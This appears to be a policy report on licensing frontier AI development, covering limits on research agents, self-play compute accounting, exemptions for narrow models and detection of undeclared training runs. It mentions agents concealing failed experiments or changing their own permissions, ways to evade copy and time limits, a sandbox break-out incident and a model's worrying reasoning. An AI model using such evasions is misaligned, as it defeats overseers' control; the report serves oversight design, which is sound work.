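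Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's rule, if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and would delay the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures depend on very uncertain assumptions, including that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. They suggest that a wait can give time for testing but can't by itself delay research by years.

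SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would limit the share of computation that the largest developers could spend on frontier research, and would forbid them to use a frontier model for such research until a set time after they last changed its weights (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). The bill doesn't yet specify the share or the length of the wait. Both rules would start in April 2027, but independent checks on the developers' figures would not begin until October 2028.

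Lifland and colleagues support the bill but point out a serious gap. Its limits apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a developer could do its research with smaller ones. They think a new model below that threshold may be better than a larger one that is several months old. Start-ups could also do research with a frontier model as soon as it went on sale, and the results might reach the developer. The 1,000 experiments might escape both limits if the agents that launched them were also below the threshold.

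| Remedy | Effect on the 1,000 experiments | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adding related runs together | They count as one run of 10^26 FLOP | Officials must prove that the runs are related |
| Licensing the research programme | The developer needs approval for the total and the purpose | The developer can mislabel its research |
| Licensing internal use | The developer needs approval for the model that launches them | A small but capable model may escape |

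Licensing internal use is the best starting point, because officials would need to examine only a few models instead of thousands of experiments. The licence should cover any model that does well on tests of research ability, whatever its size, and should include a computation budget. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that a company could break a ban on internal use by running models on unmonitored chips, so even a ban needs a reliable account of the company's computation.

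### Limits on agents

For agents in general, a licence could restrict what they may do instead of how the developer trained them. None of the main proposals sets out such limits in detail. They might look like this, with the numbers only as illustrations:

| Tier | Permissions | Copies on one task | Time before a person must review the work | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Read files and write drafts | No limit | No limit | Open |
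| Middle | Run code in a closed workspace, without passwords | 1,000 | 24 hours | Approved sites only |
| High | Change live systems or start training runs, with passwords that staff can cancel at once | 100 | 8 hours | None, except through a monitored connection |

An agent's tier would depend on both its permissions and the abilities of the model behind it. A weak model that could change live systems might do less harm than a strong model that was confined to a workspace but able to break out. The Hugging Face incident is a good reason to test whether a workspace can contain an agent before relying on that confinement.

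Each limit is easy to get around if the law defines it badly. An agent that has to stop after eight hours can leave notes for a fresh copy, so the law should count the time from the start of the task. A developer could divide one job into twenty "tasks" of 100 copies each, so the limit on copies should apply to all agents that can exchange messages or read the same files.

Officials couldn't approve every agent that a business sets up, and most of those agents will only sort invoices or answer customers. The developer's licence could require safe default settings for customers, and those who wanted the high tier would need separate approval. The limits should apply in full inside the developer, because its staff have the newest models and can remove safeguards that customers can't. A limit of 100 copies would slow defenders as well as attackers, because large teams of agents are useful for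 jobs such as searching software for flaws.

### Conditions for automated research

A research licence could give the 1,000 experiments a budget of 10^26 FLOP over three months. The developer would have to file again before exceeding that budget by more than 20%, as with a change to a registered run.

People should also approve new training runs, but not one at a time. At ten minutes each, 1,000 approvals would take one person about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end. Agents could start runs below 10^21 FLOP, which take 100 H100s about seven hours, without approval. Above that, a person could approve batches of up to 50 similar runs. The example would then need 20 decisions, each important enough to justify an afternoon of review. The small runs would still count against the budget, since Epoch AI's test shows how much research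 can be done below 10^22 FLOP.

The licence should also list events that suspend the agents' power to start new runs. These could include using chips outside the registered cluster, changing their own permissions or concealing failed experiments. A surprisingly good result should also count. If the agents found a method that cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds, the developer should have to report the method before using it in a large run, because the forecast in its filing for that run would no longer be reliable.

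### When should the strict rules begin?

AI companies have set their own thresholds for automated research. In June 2026, Anthropic also proposed that federal law require tests for it, as well as for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

| Company | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | AI doubles the speed of the company's research progress | Regular risk reports, which don't automatically block a model |
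| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | "High": like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or a superhuman research agent | Stronger security at "High"; a halt to development at "Critical" until adequate safeguards exist |
| Google DeepMind, framework of September 2025 | AI progress accelerates substantially, or AI can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before large-scale internal use |

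Commitments to halt development were common in 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes companies' promises to stop if a dangerous ability appeared before they had suitable protections. But these thresholds depend mostly on what AI has already achieved, whereas a budget or a limit on copies applies from the first day. Companies also measure their own AI against the thresholds, usually with data that nobody else can see.

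*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", the company's own threshold. In its private report, the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If strict licence conditions had begun at exactly two, Anthropic would have fallen 0.03 short of them on that figure, although METR's later estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

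Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure as they grow. A measure of how fast a company is progressing also comes late, because the company must first use the model for months.

The rules would be safer if they began with facts that an auditor can count, such as the share of research computation that agents direct and the number of runs they start without approval. A developer could need a research licence once agents directed, say, 10% of its research computation. Before the developer used each new model for research, outside testers could give the model unpublished research problems like those that Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues used. If the model did well, the wait would be longer and the budget smaller. The basic limits should apply even if it did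 poorly, because Anthropic's research seems to have accelerated with models that would probably have failed such a test.

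## How would the rules treat large-scale self-play?

Self-play is training in which a model learns from games, tasks or arguments that it or its copies generate. The developer can't describe these data in an ordinary filing because they don't exist yet. An ordinary compute count could also miss much of the computation, which can go into attempts that never change the model's parameters. A regulator could instead approve the program that generates the data, cap the total computation in the self-play loop, and test the model during training.

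### From chess to self-made tasks

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with random parameters and the rules of chess, shogi or Go. Its neural network estimated which moves in a position were good and who would win. Before each move, a search program used these estimates to explore hundreds of continuations, and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. AlphaZero played both sides. After each game, the training software adjusted the network to bring its move estimates closer to the search's choices and its predictions of the winner closer to the actual result. The improved network played the next games, so its opponent always improved with it. AlphaZero used no human games in training, and after about four hours it overtook Stockfish, a chess program already far stronger than any human.

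In self-play, a language model can write its own tasks. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model both set and solve programming puzzles. The model writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. The model must then work out the program, input or output from the other two, and the interpreter checks its answer. The reward for setting a puzzle is one minus the model's success rate at solving it, or zero if the model always or never succeeds. A puzzle it solves in two of eight attempts therefore gives a reward of 0.75. This pushes the model towards puzzles it can only just solve. The model had already learned from ordinary text and code, so the paper's phrase "zero data" describes only the self-play stage.

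*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) was closer to AlphaZero. Its language model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards.

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the strongest general system of that year, goes further than either. The model writes environments as Python programs, including the situation, the rules for how it changes and the scoring. It also writes a hint for each environment. Its reward for designing an environment depends partly on how much the hint helps and partly on whether the model wins about half the time without it. On eight reasoning and programming benchmarks, a 30-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 50.2 to 58.3. The best alternative, which trained on a fixed set of environments, reached 53.0.

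The most striking result in a single domain comes from *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), in which a 7-billion-parameter model was trained to prove theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After 200 rounds, the model had solved more of about 3,300 problems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family. The comparison favors the small model, because it had about 1,600 attempts at each problem and the large one had four.

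### What nobody knows when the run begins

An inspector can't read the training data in advance because the model generates it during training, and a sample from the first day may not represent what comes later. As the model in *SPADE* became a better designer, the share of its physics environments that revealed the governing formula at the start fell from 25% to 5%, even though the researchers hadn't changed their instructions.

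A self-play run also has no natural end. Pre-training usually stops once the developer has used the data it set aside, but Zhao and colleagues note that their self-play loop "can be repeated indefinitely". In practice, the gains often run out. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes training that succeeds early, then becomes unsustainable and may collapse. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), a mathematics model's score rises from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds, after which the model gets worse or barely improves.

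Bailey and colleagues found that one cause of the plateau was the part of their system that wrote problems. It learned to earn rewards with needlessly complicated ones, until more than 80% of its theorems ended in tangled "either-or" statements. They kept progress going by having another copy of the model mark down ugly or irrelevant problems. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) prove that, under idealised assumptions, the set of proved theorems can grow exponentially if theorems are well enough connected. A regulator shouldn't rely on self-play reaching a plateau, because researchers are working to prevent it.

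Finally, the model may surpass people without learning from human examples, as AlphaZero did. The developer then can't base its forecast on what people have achieved. Surpassing people this way seems most likely where a program can check the answers, as in chess or Lean. In creative writing or scientific judgement, the model needs another model as judge, and such judges are easy to fool. Yu and colleagues tested nine of them on 150 pairs of answers where length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead. On average, each judge chose the better answer 36% to 54% of the time. Written marking criteria raised this to 64% to 84%.

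### Does the skill carry over?

AlphaZero's chess network can only output chess moves, but a language model that trains through self-play in one subject can also improve in others. In *Absolute Zero*, two models that trained only on their own programming puzzles gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics. Similar models that trained on programming tasks written by people gained 0.65 points on average.

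Even a tiny game can have this effect. In *SPIRAL*, training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average score of a model that had only been pre-trained from 34.0 to 43.4 on eight reasoning benchmarks, and training on all three games raised it to 44.5. The three games added only 2.0 points for a Llama model already trained to follow instructions, and 1.4 for a model already trained on reasoning. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from the model learning to use abilities it already had.

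Transfer is also uneven. The gains in *SPADE* were 5.4 points in science and 4.1 in programming, but only about one point in competition mathematics. In *SCOPE*, Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) trained models on open-ended questions about documents, with a frozen copy of the model as judge. Scores on short factual questions, which the training didn't include, rose by up to 13.8 points.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) trained two networks from random parameters without any human data. One wrote small computer programs, and the other learned to predict the programs' output. The second network became steadily better at predicting real text, images and audio that it had never trained on. These networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, and no amount of such training can teach a model facts about the world. But the experiment shows that self-play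 can do more than bring out what a model learned from people.

These are all benchmark results from fairly small models. They are good evidence that reasoning skills transfer between domains, but much weaker evidence that playing games would make a model better at, say, designing a pathogen.

### Telling narrow from general

Narrow self-play improves a model within one game, simulator or proof system, while general self-play produces skills the model can use elsewhere. An inspector can't tell the two apart by the name of the environment, since self-play on Kuhn poker, a narrower game than chess, improved a model's mathematics. The inspector could look at four things instead.

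| Run | Who sets the tasks | Starting point | What the model can output | Gain on unrelated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | People, through the rules of one game | Random parameters | Legal moves | Can't take them |
| Bailey and colleagues | The model, with Lean as the checker | Language model specialised in Lean | Text, mainly proofs | Needs testing |
| *SPIRAL*, Kuhn poker only | People, through the rules of one game | General language model | Any text | 9.4 points |
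| *Absolute Zero* | The model, with Python as the checker | General or programming model | Any text | 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics |
| *SPADE* | The model, which also writes the scoring | General language model | Any text, including commands to software tools | 5.4 points in science |

The facts in the first three columns are available before the run, from the code and the starting model. The output matters most. If the model can produce only moves in a fixed game, the regulator can safely classify the run as narrow. Otherwise the developer should have to show that the run is narrow by giving the starting model and each checkpoint the same tests in unrelated subjects. An average gain of more than, say, three points would classify the run as general. The regulator should choose the tests, because a developer could pick ones on which scores hardly ever change.

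A narrow training run can still be dangerous. A model that practises only in a simulator of company networks might become excellent at hacking and nothing else. A run's narrowness should therefore affect the testing plan, but should not by itself decide whether the run needs a licence.

### Counting the attempts

By the earlier rules of thumb, generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about six. Generation therefore takes more computation than updating when less than a third of the generated tokens are used in updates. These figures exclude the computation needed to run the game or check the proof.

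The Lean experiment probably meets this condition. The system generated more than 6 billion tokens, and the prover learned only from correct proofs of problems that it solved at most half the time. Suppose that a tenth of all the tokens entered an update. Then generation took

2 × (7 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^9) = 8.4 × 10^19 FLOP,

and updating took

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (0.6 × 10^9) ≈ 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

A rule that counted only updates would record 23% of the total, but this share depends heavily on the design of the run. In the games version of *SPADE*, the model played each environment 64 times without the hint and 16 times with it, and learned only from the plays without it. If all plays were equally long, generation took 160 units and updating took 384, so the same rule would record 71%.

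At a larger scale, the choice of rule can determine whether the law applies. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with one trillion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The model generates 40 trillion tokens of attempts at programming tasks, and the developer then trains it on a tenth of them.

| What the rule counts | Self-play | Total with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
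| Updates only | 2.4 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| Updates and all attempts | 1.04 × 10^26 | 1.64 × 10^26 |
| The same, plus a judge of equal size that reads each attempt once | 1.84 × 10^26 | 2.44 × 10^26 |

Only the first total is below the 10^26 threshold that California and several federal bills use. The gap in time is even wider. On 100,000 H100s, at the earlier rates of 10% of peak speed for generation and 40% for updates, the attempts would take about 94 days and the updates about seven. The law should count every attempt, including those the developer discards, because the developer can't get the useful attempts without generating the others.

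### How the MIRI draft covers it

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues explicitly counts self-play as training. It defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, and its examples include "iterative self-play or curriculum training". Self-play on an existing model would fall under the post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP, while a run that started from random parameters, as AlphaZero's did, would fall under the general cap of 10^24 FLOP.

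The draft is less clear about whether the operations used to generate attempts count toward the total. It measures training by the number of mathematical operations "done" and doesn't mention generated attempts. Under the definition, the whole process is the training run, so the natural reading includes them, but a developer could argue that generating text is merely using the model. Adding one sentence to the definition of FLOP would settle this.

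The reporting rule fits self-play less well. The developer can't show inspectors "all training data" before a self-play run, so a strict inspector could block every such run above 10^22 FLOP. The simplest fix would be to accept the code that generates the data in place of the data.

The Lean experiment, at roughly 10^20 FLOP, would not need approval under the draft's rules on training runs. The draft's separate restrictions on AI research might still cover work of that size.

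### What the filing could fix

For the trillion-parameter example, a filing might contain these commitments:

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Environments | The code that creates and runs the tasks, any outside documents it draws on, and a list of forbidden subjects, such as breaking into computer systems |
| Reward rule | The exact formula for setting and for solving tasks, and the identity of any model that acts as judge |
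| Compute ceiling | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP for the self-play stage, including discarded attempts and any judging |
| Checkpoints | A saved copy after every 10^25 FLOP, with tests in programming, in unrelated subjects and for dangerous abilities |

When the model writes its own environments, the developer can't list them all but can set limits for the model to work within. *SPADE* set six categories of skill for the games and supplied 15,000 documents on mathematics and science as raw material. Without such documents, the model at one point produced the same maze task 41 times in a row. The best general method therefore still depends on some human data, which an inspector could examine before the run.

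The reward rule deserves as much attention as the environments, because it determines what the model learns to do in them. A developer could keep the same simulated network and switch the reward from repairing flaws to exploiting them. Developers should therefore have to submit a new filing for any change to the reward rule or any new family of environments, but not for new tasks of an approved kind.

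Without the ceiling, the run would have no set end. Checkpoints should depend on computation used rather than time elapsed, since AlphaZero needed only hours to pass the best existing chess program. In the example, they would come about every ten days. The tests should cover behaviour as well as ability, because Zhao and colleagues found that a Llama model trained with their method occasionally wrote worrying chains of reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment".

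The developer should also keep everything the model generates. At about four bytes per token, 40 trillion tokens would take up 160 terabytes, which fits on eight large hard drives. After each checkpoint, inspectors could search this data for forbidden subjects.

After a few checkpoints, the developer could add a forecast of further progress. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to their model's progress and used it to estimate where it would level off. The estimate fell by less than 2% when they left out the last 30% of the run. Such a curve wouldn't predict a sudden new ability, but a checkpoint far above it would give the regulator a clear reason to pause the run and find out what had changed.

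## How could narrow, beneficial work be exempted?

A licensing law could include a safe harbour that either exempts defined kinds of narrow work or presumes that the authority will approve them. A weather model may take as much computation to train as a small language model, but nobody can use it to write a computer virus. The exemption should depend on what a model can produce and what data it learns from, because a label such as "medical" is a poor guide to either. Some narrow models, especially in biology, may need stricter treatment than general models of the same size.

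### Five forms, and who has to prove what

| Form | How it works | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Listed domain | The law names exempt fields, such as weather forecasting | The developer shows that its project belongs to the field; officials must then show that it is dangerous |
| Technical test | The law exempts models that stay within measurable limits | The developer supplies the evidence, and officials can repeat the tests |
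| Fast-track form | The developer files a short form instead of a full application | The developer describes the project; officials must find a reason to ask for more |
| Presumption of approval | The developer applies as usual, but officials normally say yes | Officials must justify a refusal |
| Higher limit under supervision | The developer may exceed the ordinary cap while officials watch | The developer, throughout the run |

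The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses several of these forms. Article IV(4) would let the treaty's technical body create carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its Director-General considers safe, though the United States or China could veto any of them. A carve-out could allow supervised runs above the cap of 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

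This presumption may help less than it seems to, because the carve-out doesn't expressly bind the American and Chinese inspectors, who would still have to approve the run in writing. The carve-out also doesn't mention the separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which a hospital adapting an existing model would reach first.

The Director-General would also have to judge in advance that an activity is safe, even though Scher and colleagues themselves have doubts about such forecasts. This is fairly easy for a driving model but much harder for "medical technology", which could include both a program that reads X-rays and one that designs viruses for gene therapy.

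The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would offer a free fast-track form of less than two pages. According to TheZvi, the bill's examples of suitable systems are self-driving cars, navigation, recommendation engines, fraud detection, weather forecasting, mineral exploration, economic forecasting, search engines and image generators. TheZvi is less confident about the later examples, and argues that the decision should depend mostly on what a system can do rather than what it is for.

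The bill's treatment of weather models caused a public dispute. In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Neil Chilson wrote that the new agency would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe (2024), in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, replied for the Center that the bill explicitly exempted weather models. A fast-track form is not quite an exemption, because someone still has to file it and an official can still question it. But few weather companies would ever have needed the form. Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast model for about four weeks on 32 chips, each with a peak rate of 275 trillion operations a second. Even at that peak rate, the total would be

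32 × (275 × 10^12) × (2.4 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP,

about a fiftieth of the amount at which the bill's duties would begin.

The Center for AI Policy broadened the exemption in its 2025 bill, which would exempt developers that create "narrow AI with limited applications". This wording needs a test for what counts as limited, or any developer could claim to qualify.

### California's failed exemption

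An early version of California's SB 1047 let developers exempt themselves before training. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, a developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* explains that the developer would certify this under penalty of perjury. A developer that made a good-faith mistake had 30 days to report it and stop operating until it met the ordinary requirements.

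The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer had to decide whether a model qualified for the exemption before the model existed, but could only know by testing it. The Chamber was right about this, but it exaggerated when it added that this would prevent training, since a developer without the exemption could still train if it took the required precautions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed in *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis of the bill, that the exemption was confusing. It removed the exemption in June 2024, adding that it made little sense to fully exempt some models from a bill that treated every model of that size as risky.

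An exemption granted before training should rest on facts available at that point, such as the data and the type of output, rather than on a developer's prediction that its general-purpose model will be harmless.

### Testing whether a model is narrow

The EU already has a test of this kind. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Specialised models above this threshold fall outside the rules if they lack general abilities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). Its examples are models for transcribing speech, sharpening images, forecasting weather and playing games.

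An official can check the type of output before a run, but the rest of the test is vague. Technology's Legal Edge points out that the guidelines don't define the "significant generality" that can bring a smaller model under the rules or exempt a larger one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the guidelines as non-binding and calls for case-by-case assessment. In practice, each developer has to classify its own model first and risk being wrong.

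Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) examined four ways to tell a general system from one with a fixed purpose. A regulator could count the distinct tasks a system can do, measure how well it does them, test how easily it adapts to new ones, or look for abilities that nobody trained it to have. Adaptability matters most for an exemption, because it shows what someone else could turn the model into. A regulator could measure it by fine-tuning a copy on a few unrelated tasks with a small, fixed amount of computation. A model that can output only weather maps, or only game moves as in narrow self-play, doesn't need this test.

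### The case for "Tool AI"

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre calls for an industry built around "Tool AI", meaning systems that people can control and that don't replace them. The least worrying kinds are strong in only one of autonomy (such as a bot that bids at auctions), generality (a small language model) and intelligence (the Go program AlphaGo). Systems that combine two of these properties are more useful but need much more care.

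Aguirre thinks society would lose surprisingly little by stopping there. Specialised models already outperform people at predicting protein structures and at many games, with far less computation than his cap allows. Biologists and chemists could use better tools without being replaced by "a million digital geniuses". He admits that some cures would take longer and that this would be a real loss. But people could not undo a catastrophe, and they could still build more general systems later, once they knew how to do it safely.

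Recent medical results give this argument some support. In January 2025, Vázquez Torres and colleagues reported in *Nature* that proteins designed with a specialised AI tool had protected mice from lethal snake toxins. Later that year, Xu and colleagues published a trial of rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine developed with specialised generative models to treat a fatal lung disease. After 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out had risen by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fallen by 20 on a placebo. The trial had only 71 patients and mainly tested safety, so the result is encouraging but doesn't establish that the drug works.

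The best-known objection comes from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that acts on its own will usually be faster and more useful than one that waits for instructions, so companies will keep turning their tools into agents. This seems right as an economic forecast, and it means Tool AI would need rules to keep it a tool. Aguirre also warns that Tool AI, like a chainsaw, isn't safe merely because it is a tool.

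### Why narrow doesn't mean safe

In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had reversed one setting in a drug-discovery model so that it favored toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 of them, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules. Their model was narrow, built for medical use, and well below any compute threshold.

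Biden's revoked executive order addressed this danger by setting a lower reporting threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations. S. 5616, the lapsed bill in the U.S. Congress, also named specialised models but gave them the same threshold as general ones, 10^26.

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in February 2025, shows how much this difference matters. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so its training took about

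6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Evo 2's training compute is 22 times the threshold in Biden's order, but S. 5616 would have covered only models trained with at least about 45 times as much compute as Evo 2. The EU's guidelines would apparently also exclude Evo 2, because it generates DNA instead of language.

Even a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would miss many biological tools. Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaFold 2, the model that transformed protein structure prediction, took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A lower threshold is still worth having for the largest models, but the type of training data is a better guide in biology. A law could require a filing for any model, regardless of size, that is trained on data about toxins or viruses that infect people.

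The evidence of danger has grown since 2025, though it remains mixed. In March 2025, the US National Academies concluded that existing AI tools could help design toxins but could not design a new virus. Six months later, King and colleagues fine-tuned Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of these overcame bacteria that resisted the natural virus, so the method could help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The viruses can't infect people, and the researchers started from a very small, well-studied natural one. Designing a virus that infects people would be much harder, but the Academies' conclusion already looks less reassuring.

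AI can also weaken existing defences. Synthetic DNA companies screen their orders for dangerous sequences. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used protein design tools to rewrite 72 toxins and other dangerous proteins on a computer, and found that some screening software missed many of the new versions. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading biological tools in 2025 and put 13 in their highest risk class. Eight of the 13 were fully open for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards.

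However, a design is only one step towards a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. About 5% of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet. The models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may help more. Still, the result is a reason to allow most biological research after a filing and some precautions, rather than ban it.

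### How an exemption can be abused or outgrown

The simplest way to abuse the exemption is to train a general model and call it medical. A drug company could truthfully say it wanted a model for finding medicines, then train it on the whole internet because broad knowledge helps. The exemption should therefore limit the training data and the type of output. If the model can produce free text or code, the developer should have to show that the model does no better than a small, harmless language model on general tests that the regulator chooses. The regulator should repeat these tests at checkpoints.

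Fine-tuning can change an exempt model after its release, and the Assembly committee's analysis suggests that this takes little training. Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI's advice implied that about 200,000 could start to change a model's behaviour, some 65 million times fewer. The committee also found that an early draft of SB 1047 would have let a developer avoid most of its duties by copying its own model, because the copy counted as a "derivative".

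The Arc Institute tried to make Evo 2 safer by leaving viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. Black and colleagues (2025) then fine-tuned a version of it on 110 viruses that infect people, which made it better at predicting the sequences of other human viruses. It remained poor at recognising mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Removing data helps, but the protection is weak once anyone can download the weights. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) suggests restricting the most dangerous new data at their source while leaving most biological data open, which would make this kind of fine-tuning harder.

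A general agent can also make a narrow tool much more powerful. In *The Virtual Lab*, Swanson and colleagues (2025) had a team of agents based on GPT-4o choose and run specialised protein tools under a human researcher's guidance. The agents designed 92 small antibodies, two of which bound better to recent variants of the COVID-19 virus. The combined system could do a wider range of tasks than any of the protein tools alone. Aguirre favours combining narrow parts like this as long as people can follow and control the whole. An exemption for a protein tool shouldn't extend to every agent that can use it.

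| Problem | Condition on the exemption |
|---|---|
| A general model with a narrow label | Limits on data and outputs, and general tests at checkpoints |
| Later fine-tuning | Tests on a fine-tuned copy before release; the exemption's limits apply to every copy; no public weights if the data or outputs are hazardous |
| Use by a general agent | The exemption covers the tool alone, and the agent's operator needs its own permission for hazardous tools |
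| Progress in the field | Expiry after two years, with a short renewal form |
| A mistake in the original decision | A duty to report surprising abilities, after which the regulator can reopen the exemption |

The last condition resembles an EU rule. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a developer that contests a model's systemic-risk status must still meet its ordinary duties during the review. If the Commission agrees with the developer but the facts later change or turn out to be wrong, the developer must notify the Commission again.

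A developer shouldn't be fined for an honest mistake, just as it shouldn't be fined for a wrong forecast in a filing. But it should stop distributing the model while the regulator decides whether to withdraw the exemption.

### Three applications

A regulator that receives applications for a weather model, a protein design model and a general reasoning model for drug discovery can ask the same questions about each.

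| Question | Weather model | Protein design model | Drug discovery model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the run? | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 FLOP of post-training on a general model that took 3 × 10^26 |
| What does it learn from? | Decades of weather records | Protein sequences | Chemistry and biology papers, after general text and code |
| What can it output? | Maps of wind, rain and temperature | Protein sequences | Any text or code |
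| Could its outputs help someone cause mass deaths? | Hardly | Yes, for example by designing toxins | Yes, in several ways |
| Does it have general abilities? | No | No | Yes |
| What could fine-tuning or an agent add? | Little | Knowledge of toxins and viruses missing from its data | New abilities in almost any field |
| Decision | Exempt after a two-page form | Filing and safety conditions, with a presumption of approval | Full licence |

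The weather model is the easy case. Under the draft treaty, it would still need the inspectors' approval, and weather forecasting isn't one of the named exceptions, so any special treatment would depend on the Director-General. A better law would exempt the model unless the developer changed what it could produce. If the developer later merged it with a language model so that farmers could ask it questions, the combined model would need a new assessment.

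The protein model is just as narrow but much more dangerous. Biden's order would have required the developer to report the run, whereas the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have presumed it low-concern because of its size. The regulator should require the developer to remove toxins and human viruses from the data, keep the weights on its own servers and screen both customers and designs. If the developer agreed, the run could go ahead after 30 days unless the regulator gave reasons to refuse. These conditions would burden universities, which often publish their models so that others can check and build on them. The regulator could reduce this burden by letting approved researchers use the full model on a secure server.

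The drug discovery model has the weakest case for an exemption, although its purpose is the most appealing. It could also write malware, and its post-training is 20 times the limit in the draft treaty. The obvious exemption to request would be one for "medical technology", and officials would find it hard to refuse a company that promised new cancer drugs. They should treat the model like any other general model of its size, and consider its medical benefits when they decide on its release.

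A drug company may not need to train its own model. It could rent a general model that another developer had already licensed and connect it to its own narrow chemistry tools. The company would then need permission for the model to use those tools, but not for a new training run.

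## How would a regulator find unregistered or misdeclared runs?

A regulator could check a declared run fairly well today, using records that developers and cloud companies already keep. It could probably also find an undeclared run on tens of thousands of chips in one place, but it might miss one on a few hundred. In their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues distinguish between understating the computation in a declared run and not declaring the run at all.

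### Checking a declared run

The simplest check compares the developer's chip-based and model-based estimates of training computation. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. For gaps between those two levels, the regulator needs other evidence. For example, if a developer declared the sample run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP as 0.9 × 10^26, the figure would be off by a factor of just over three.

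Electricity gives a third estimate. With its share of servers and cooling, an H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them draw 140 megawatts. Over the 88 days of the sample run they use

140 × 88 × 24 ≈ 296,000 megawatt-hours.

A run of 0.9 × 10^26 would have taken 26 days and about 88,000 megawatt-hours. The developer could reply that the chips spent the other 62 days serving customers. Electricity readings couldn't confirm or refute this because power use alone doesn't distinguish training from other heavy computing, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out. Nobody has published an error rate for a test based on power use.

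Cloud providers' records are more specific, since providers already track how many chips each customer used, for how long and how they were connected, in order to bill them. Software that classifies such records has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but only where nobody was trying to disguise the work. Erben and colleagues add that the records usually give only an upper limit on the size of a run, and are less useful when the developer and the cloud provider are the same company. A European regulator would also have trouble demanding the records, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

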